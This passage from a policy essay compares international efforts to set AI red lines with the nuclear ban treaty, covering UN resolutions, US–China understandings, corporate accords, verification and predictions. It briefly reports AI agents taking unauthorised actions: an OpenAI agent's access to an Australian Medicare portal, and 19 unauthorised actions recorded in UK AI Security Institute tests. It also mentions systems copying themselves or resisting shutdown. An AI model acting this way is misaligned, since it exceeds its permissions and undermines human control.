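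Other official texts contain more specific words, but governments have left themselves ways around most of them.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Words on what is unacceptable | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO ethics recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states, including China but not the United States | AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" | Voluntary |
| UN resolution drafted by the United States, March 2024 | The General Assembly, without a vote | Stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" | Voluntary |
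| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | European and some other states | Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Binding, but each party decides |
| UN resolution on nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 states in favour, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Humans must keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | Voluntary |

The UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command is the clearest attempt by states without nuclear weapons to draw an AI red line for those that have them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. False or corrupted data could mislead an AI system used in nuclear command during a crisis and lead to a hasty decision to launch. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: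 Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

Several of them had already accepted the substance of the resolution. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the other NPT members that they would keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle. Their votes are therefore not evidence that they want computers to launch missiles. The resolution also presents human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated, which a nuclear power might object to. Some probably also objected to other states telling them how to manage their command systems.

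The Council of Europe convention is the closest thing to a general treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped draft it, along with European countries, the United States and Japan. The United States pressed for stricter rules for governments than for private companies, and the final version lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. The convention also doesn't require any state to ban anything, so a government that assesses mass surveillance and decides to allow it has met its duty under the relevant article.

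The European Union's bans on practices such as social scoring are still the strongest example, because they are law and apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe. The EU can impose them because no large AI company wants to lose the European market. Paraguay or Kenya could pass the same law, but companies would find it much easier to leave those countries than to redesign a product.

Most of these lines concern what people do with AI. No state or bloc appears to have proposed a draft to the UN that would ban dangerous behaviour by general-purpose systems, such as copying themselves without authorisation or resisting being switched off. Many governments have a different priority. Kommersant reported that in November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North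 Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution asks for wider access to the technology for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It does not cover military uses, and Western governments objected to its provisions on sharing technology.

The vote partly reflects Russia's diplomatic support, so not all 79 states should be counted as indifferent to safety. But a government with few computers and little research money may reasonably worry more about being left behind than about a catastrophe caused by a system that does not yet exist. Most of the states without nuclear weapons had given up any wish to own them before they began campaigning for a ban, whereas hardly any state wants to give up AI.

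### Washington, Beijing and the UN

The United States has consistently opposed global rules on AI since 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". An American representative repeated the objection at the Council a year later. The Chinese representative called instead for limits and close cooperation, and his colleague Fu Cong accused "some major powers" of using monopoly to preserve their technological superiority, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

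China presents itself as the ally of countries without frontier AI, but its record only partly supports this. It backed the UN panel and was open in Geneva to a protocol on autonomous weapons, but it abstained on every General Assembly resolution about those weapons. China is also behind in the most advanced chips, so a limit on the leading AI companies would hold back American companies more than Chinese ones.

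While the United States was rejecting UN rules, it began to discuss AI directly with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue in November. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to share its technology. The dialogue had begun, according to an 11 November headline linked from *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

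Eight days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua was more general, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "reasonable" regulation that would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

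This is the closest the two main developer states have come to drawing a red line together, but its wording is vague. "Major" could exclude most of the strikes that armies carry out in a war, and "involved" covers a person who approves a hundred targets in an hour. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two states were also still competing, and three days before the summit the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

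At home, the American government relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Other governments did not sign it and have no say in choosing the auditors, even where the companies' systems are widely used.

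### Dilution and a private arrangement

Unlike the nuclear powers, which boycotted the ban negotiations, the developer states have taken part in AI diplomacy. China has taken part in almost all of it. The United States came closest to a boycott when it voted against the UN panel, but it takes part in the Geneva talks and has helped write several of the texts.

The record on autonomous weapons is consistent with states joining negotiations and weakening the texts. American and Russian delegates removed the human check on targets from the September 2026 draft. The United States may not have needed to do much in November, since Russian obstruction was enough under the consensus rule. The nuclear powers gave up this kind of influence over the nuclear ban treaty when they boycotted the 2017 negotiations.

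So far there is hardly any international text on general-purpose AI for the United States to weaken. It rejects a UN role in this area and deals separately with China and with its own companies. It combined the two approaches during the Geneva conference, when the American delegation cited that week's talks between Trump and Xi on human control while declining to accept a binding treaty, Antena 3 reported. The delegation thus used understandings between the two leaders to argue that other states did not need a rule.

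The understanding from Shenzhen has no published text, so other states cannot join it or tell whether the two parties are keeping to it. There is a good argument for starting with these two countries, because they build most of the leading systems and can reach an agreement faster than 193 governments. Cold War arms control also mostly began between Washington and Moscow. Only three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but they wrote down a clear prohibition, and more than 100 other states then joined.

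Australia, which has no frontier AI developer, has opened an inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was built in the United States, and Australia had no part in deciding what it was allowed to do or how its developer supervised it. Access to one portal is very far from a catastrophe and does not establish that worse harm is likely. But Australia can claim standing because an incident has already happened on its own systems, a claim most countries could not make about nuclear war.

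Australia can investigate, ask OpenAI for its records and apply its own law to what happened in its jurisdiction. It is also a close American ally and a market OpenAI would not want to lose, so the company has reason to cooperate. A poorer country might struggle even to find out which agent had entered its systems. Neither country is part of the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

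## What the nuclear record predicts for AI

States that do not develop AI could try to set red lines for it the way the ban treaty's supporters set theirs, by majority vote and without waiting for the countries that have the technology. The nuclear record gives some idea of what would follow, but it is a single case whose outcome is not yet settled. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect how much pressure outside states can apply.

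### Nuclear analogies for AI

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on parts of nuclear history other than the ban treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The chapter covers the NPT, the IAEA and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, but it does not discuss the ban treaty.

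Hatz accepts the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: software is harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead the field, AI changes very quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps policymakers avoid policies that failed, and makes bold proposals respectable. The Soviet Union, for example, rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a country that is behind in AI might reject a freeze on development for the same reason. This is a good defence of using nuclear history as a source of ideas, but a forecast needs more, because it assumes that similar causes will produce similar results.

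McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that the NPT attached a stigma to countries that consider acquiring nuclear weapons, and that a similar treaty might stigmatise the most dangerous uses of AI. He also sees limits to this approach, because AI is a much broader technology than nuclear weapons and, once someone has paid for the initial breakthrough, others can copy much of it fairly easily. He suggests starting with narrow military uses, or with one power taking a cautious step and persuading its rivals to do the same.

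Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison, arguing that the technologies are too different for an agency like the IAEA to work well. This is an objection to copying the nuclear inspectorate, but a ban treaty could do without an inspectorate, as the nuclear ban largely has.

The prediction for AI depends on which treaty is taken as the precedent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that governments can agree on red lines despite mutual distrust. The superpowers helped write both treaties, so these examples support an agreement led by Washington and Beijing but offer little evidence of what other countries could achieve on their own. The NPT also stigmatises states that newly acquire nuclear weapons, so an AI treaty modelled on it could hold back states not yet developing the technology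 while leaving the leading states in place.

The writers who draw on the ban treaty mostly apply it to autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, concludes from it that treaties can shape norms without the consent of the states that own the weapons, and that talks should be open to all states and "blockable by none". Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) uses it as one of three models, with the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and credits all three to a common purpose, majority voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. Those features explain how supporters got a strong text quickly, but a strong text does not by itself change how those states behave. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* claims that earlier treaties of this kind "dramatically altered" the conduct of countries outside them and calls the nuclear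 ban similar. Nothing in the nuclear powers' conduct since 2017 supports that comparison. A critic at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complained that the ban's drafters handed the "to do" list to nuclear-armed states that did not want it.

Proposals to limit the most advanced AI tend to give outsiders a smaller role. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of a governing council, which other states with significant power or leverage over AI might later join. Membership would thus depend on a country's influence over AI, whereas the ban treaty's supporters claimed a say over nuclear weapons because those weapons could harm them.

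### What one case can show

Hatz notes that historians of the early atomic age warn of an "n=1 problem", since history ran only once. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often a ban written without a technology's owners fails to change their behaviour, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The average estimate is then 50 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession divides the number of failures plus one by the number of cases plus two, so a single failure raises the estimate to 67 per cent. But the analyst could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is above 22 per cent. Counting the landmine treaty as a success, because of American restraint, would bring the estimate back to 50 per cent.

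The nuclear case is more useful as evidence about causes. American allies stayed out of the ban treaty largely because they relied on American protection, and the treaty's supporters won votes because the General Assembly decides by majority. Where the same cause operates in AI, the same result is more likely. McNamara, Hatz and others have identified most of the differences between the two technologies. Judging whether each difference strengthens or weakens outside pressure on AI requires a further, untested inference from the ban treaty's record.

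### Companies, customers and chips

Governments own all the nuclear weapons, but private companies own the leading AI systems, which probably makes outside pressure stronger. Unlike the makers of nuclear weapons, AI developers have customers in most countries, constantly need new investment, and can change their own rules without a vote in parliament. But McNamara points out that profit may conflict with safety and that Washington has less control over these companies than over its own arsenal. Companies also cannot join a treaty, so a government has to bind them, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary promises.

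Some jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer have leverage because developers want to sell there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and describes a dispute about how far European law reaches. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for its European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. The cost argument seems stronger for a red line on how a model behaves, although a company can also keep a product out of Europe.

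Several countries that are not developing advanced AI also control parts of its supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud computing could make a halt effective without every country's agreement. The ban treaty's members had no comparable control, because the nuclear powers already had their bomb material. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military support, so they would be reluctant to use their position against the United States. Foreign researchers at American companies give their home governments even less leverage, since those governments cannot easily make them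 leave.

Most countries depend on the developers more than the developers depend on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI would expose other countries' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Some governments choose this dependence. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to win access to advanced American models. Like an umbrella state, such a country gets something valuable from a powerful partner and could lose it by supporting a ban. This dependence weakens outside pressure, and could weaken it further as more hospitals, banks and ministries rely on foreign models.

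### Victims and benefits

The ban's supporters could point to survivors of Hiroshima and to contaminated land in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can testify to them, which weakens the case for red lines against catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They also report that in ten test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Like the false alarms of the Cold War, those events show that controls can fail, but not how bad the result could be.

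Narrower red lines would cover harms that already have victims. Schwab and colleagues explain that a developer's training choices determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but people can then make the images in any country where the model is available. A government whose citizens suffer this harm has as good a claim to be heard as one whose citizens were exposed to nuclear fallout.

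Outside pressure is also weaker for AI because non-developing states want its benefits, while the ban treaty's members had no comparable wish for nuclear weapons. Many of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied are more concerned with getting a fair share of the gains than with the risks. The NPT could offer peaceful nuclear technology in return for renouncing the bomb, but non-developing states could not make a similar offer in an AI treaty of their own, because the developer states have most of the models and computing power.

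### Counting warheads and testing models

In principle an inspector can count warheads, but has to test an AI model to learn what it can do, and different tests may give different answers. This makes it harder for outsiders to define a red line and to show that a developer has crossed it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a ban on dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself unaided, but notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would hold up against a developer trying to evade it. He therefore works with a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to verify.

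Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about such a limit. If the chips used for the largest training runs had built-in means of checking their use, most of the foreseeable problems would be ones nuclear inspectors have already solved. Algorithms and data are harder to track, which matters because they keep improving. Finke acknowledges that developers can get a more capable model each year from the same amount of computing. Treaty members would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to hold the danger constant, and would need developers' knowledge to do it well. The ban treaty's members, by contrast, have never had to revise their definition of a nuclear weapon.

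### Systems not yet built, and the pace of AI

It should be easier to ban something before anyone depends on it. Mines Action Canada draws this lesson from the nearly 72 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the adoption of the ban treaty. The delay alone is weak evidence, because the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. Blinding lasers are a better example. Governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness in 1995, before armies relied on them. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* says supporters of rules on autonomous weapons cite this precedent "for good reason".

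Governments also gave up little when they banned blinding lasers. AI companies, by contrast, are spending enormous sums to build the systems that some campaigners want to prohibit, and governments expect military and economic advantages from those systems. A system can therefore have powerful defenders before it exists. Still, no country's security depends on superintelligence today, so outside pressure should be stronger than it was against existing nuclear arsenals.

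That advantage may not last long. The ban's supporters took seven years to get from the 2010 NPT document to a treaty text, and what a warhead could do changed little in that time. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an increase of around 270 times in about three years. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the measure covers only some kinds of work, mainly programming.

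Even so, negotiators who took seven years would probably finish with rules for systems that nobody used any more. To allow for the speed of AI development, Finke suggests letting states leave an AI agreement with four months' notice instead of the ban treaty's twelve. He chose four months because a builder has completed a frontier data centre in about that time. If members had to wait twelve months to leave, they could hardly respond in time to a rival outside the agreement that was catching up.

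### Predictions that could fail

The predictions in the table apply to a binding AI treaty that states that do not develop advanced AI write without the agreement of the United States and China. Most of the predictions do not apply if those two countries help to write it. That is a real possibility, since both have taken part in most of the AI talks so far.

| Prediction | Nuclear basis | AI feature that might break it | Event that would refute it |
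|---|---|---|---|
| A majority can adopt a text on at least one AI red line | 122 states adopted the ban treaty | States want AI's benefits and disagree about its dangers | The General Assembly votes down a proposal to negotiate, or the talks end without a text |
| The United States and China reject the treaty or stay out | No nuclear-armed state has joined | A system that nobody controls would also endanger its builder | Either one ratifies within five years of adoption |
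| American allies split, and most drop out once the rules would bind them | 24 NATO members went to Oslo, one negotiated, none joined | No AI alliance is as close as NATO, and the EU has its own AI law | Most NATO members sign over American objections |
| The line falls on a simple category, not a measured capability | Article 1 bans any nuclear weapon, whatever its size | The danger lies in what a model can do | The main prohibition in the adopted text depends on a capability test |
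| Effects appear first in finance, public procurement and national law | Some banks and funds sold shares while arsenals grew | Developers can rewrite their safety rules within weeks | A leading developer tightens a threshold and cites the treaty before any bank, public buyer or legislature does |
| Most members give up little by joining | Nearly all had already renounced nuclear weapons | Every country uses AI | Within five years, most members have stopped using an AI service in order to comply |

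So far the evidence for a majority text comes from autonomous weapons, where 163 states backed a call to negotiate. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots urged willing governments to go ahead even if others refused to join. The evidence for general-purpose AI is much weaker. A supporter of the Global Call, interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, hoped that governments would launch treaty negotiations by the end of 2026 through a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement. No negotiations had begun by early December. If nobody asks the General Assembly for them by 2030, the prediction will still be technically untested but will look much less plausible.

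The safest prediction is that the developer states will stay out of a treaty on AI red lines. In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign even a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

American allies have already begun to divide over autonomous weapons. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among the 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on these weapons, but Britain was not (Moyes 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). Fourteen months later, diplomats named France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law. This fits the nuclear pattern, though it is not a clean test because the autonomous weapons talks included the United States. Japan warned in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, that a nuclear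 ban without the nuclear powers would also deepen divisions among states without nuclear weapons.

It is harder to predict where a treaty would draw its line. In the laws and policies that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, which supports the idea that governments prefer simple categories. But *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the NPT, combines two limits on computing power with a ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. A limit on computing power is neither a simple category nor a test of ability, so a treaty built on one would show that the table leaves out an option. Lawyers also disagree about which kinds of rule work. The Lieber Institute article warns that if a rule rests on a single measurement, states will argue over gradations,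 and that rules based on categories are easier to evade than rules about what a system may do.

The prediction about early effects could easily fail. Nuclear policy changes slowly because governments make it behind closed doors and plan for decades ahead. An AI company could adopt a popular red line within weeks to reassure customers, perhaps before a parliament had finished debating it. Such a change would count as an effect of the treaty only if the company cited the treaty or the change was hard to explain otherwise, since developers also revise their thresholds in response to accidents, competitors and their own governments.

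### Why the precedent may be too pessimistic

A nuclear weapon protects its owner by threatening others, but an AI system that nobody could control would protect no one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an essay on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any government that understood this would want a ban for its own safety. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that Britain first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. Like the ban treaty, this approach would start with a prohibition without waiting for the strongest powers to agree. Unlike most of the treaty's members, Britain would be giving something up, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

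If the argument is right, non-developing states would have to persuade Washington and Beijing of a fact, rather than shame them into acting against their own interests. Evidence and accidents can help to persuade them. Some developers are partly persuaded already. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. If the two governments were persuaded, a treaty text written by other countries could be a useful starting point, even if neither government had wanted it at first.

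The ban treaty may also have come too late in the history of nuclear weapons to be a good precedent for AI. Hatz cites research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when shock at the atomic bomb briefly made it possible for serious people to propose international control. The ban's supporters began their work in 2010, when nuclear weapons had been part of military planning for over sixty years. AI today is arguably closer to the earlier period, and a serious accident could create a similar opening.

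The main weakness of this case is that leaders can understand a danger and still run the risk. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Both superpowers still kept building weapons for years. A government may also believe that its own companies can control a system that a rival's could not. And the argument covers only loss of control. A state that uses AI for mass surveillance or cyberattacks may gain from it while others suffer, much as a nuclear power does.

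### Why it may be too optimistic

The ban's supporters have not persuaded any of the nine nuclear-armed states to join. Campaigners for AI red lines would start with fewer advantages, since they have no equivalent of the Hiroshima survivors and the technology would change during negotiations.

AI could have many more holders than nuclear weapons do. McNamara warns that easy copying will put any stigma under serious pressure. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can reliably recall them. A ban first aimed at two governments might later have to restrain dozens of countries and thousands of private groups.

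Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, is even more sceptical. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that international rules cannot bind the United States because it treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that enforcing European law against frontier developers is politically fragile. He advises countries without such developers to concentrate on how people use AI. Lawyers writing for Just Security also think these countries have little control over the most extreme risks, but still consider a treaty necessary.

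The pessimists have the better argument about limits on building the most powerful AI systems. States that aren't building these systems agree with each other less than the ban's supporters did, have less time, and have more to lose by offending the systems' owners. Their main source of leverage is control over chips, but the countries that have it are mostly close American partners.

The nuclear precedent is probably too discouraging about limits on how AI is used. A nuclear power can keep its warheads at home, but an AI company has to offer its product abroad to earn money there, and foreign governments can forbid particular uses without Washington's consent. They have not done much of this yet. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they studied were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.
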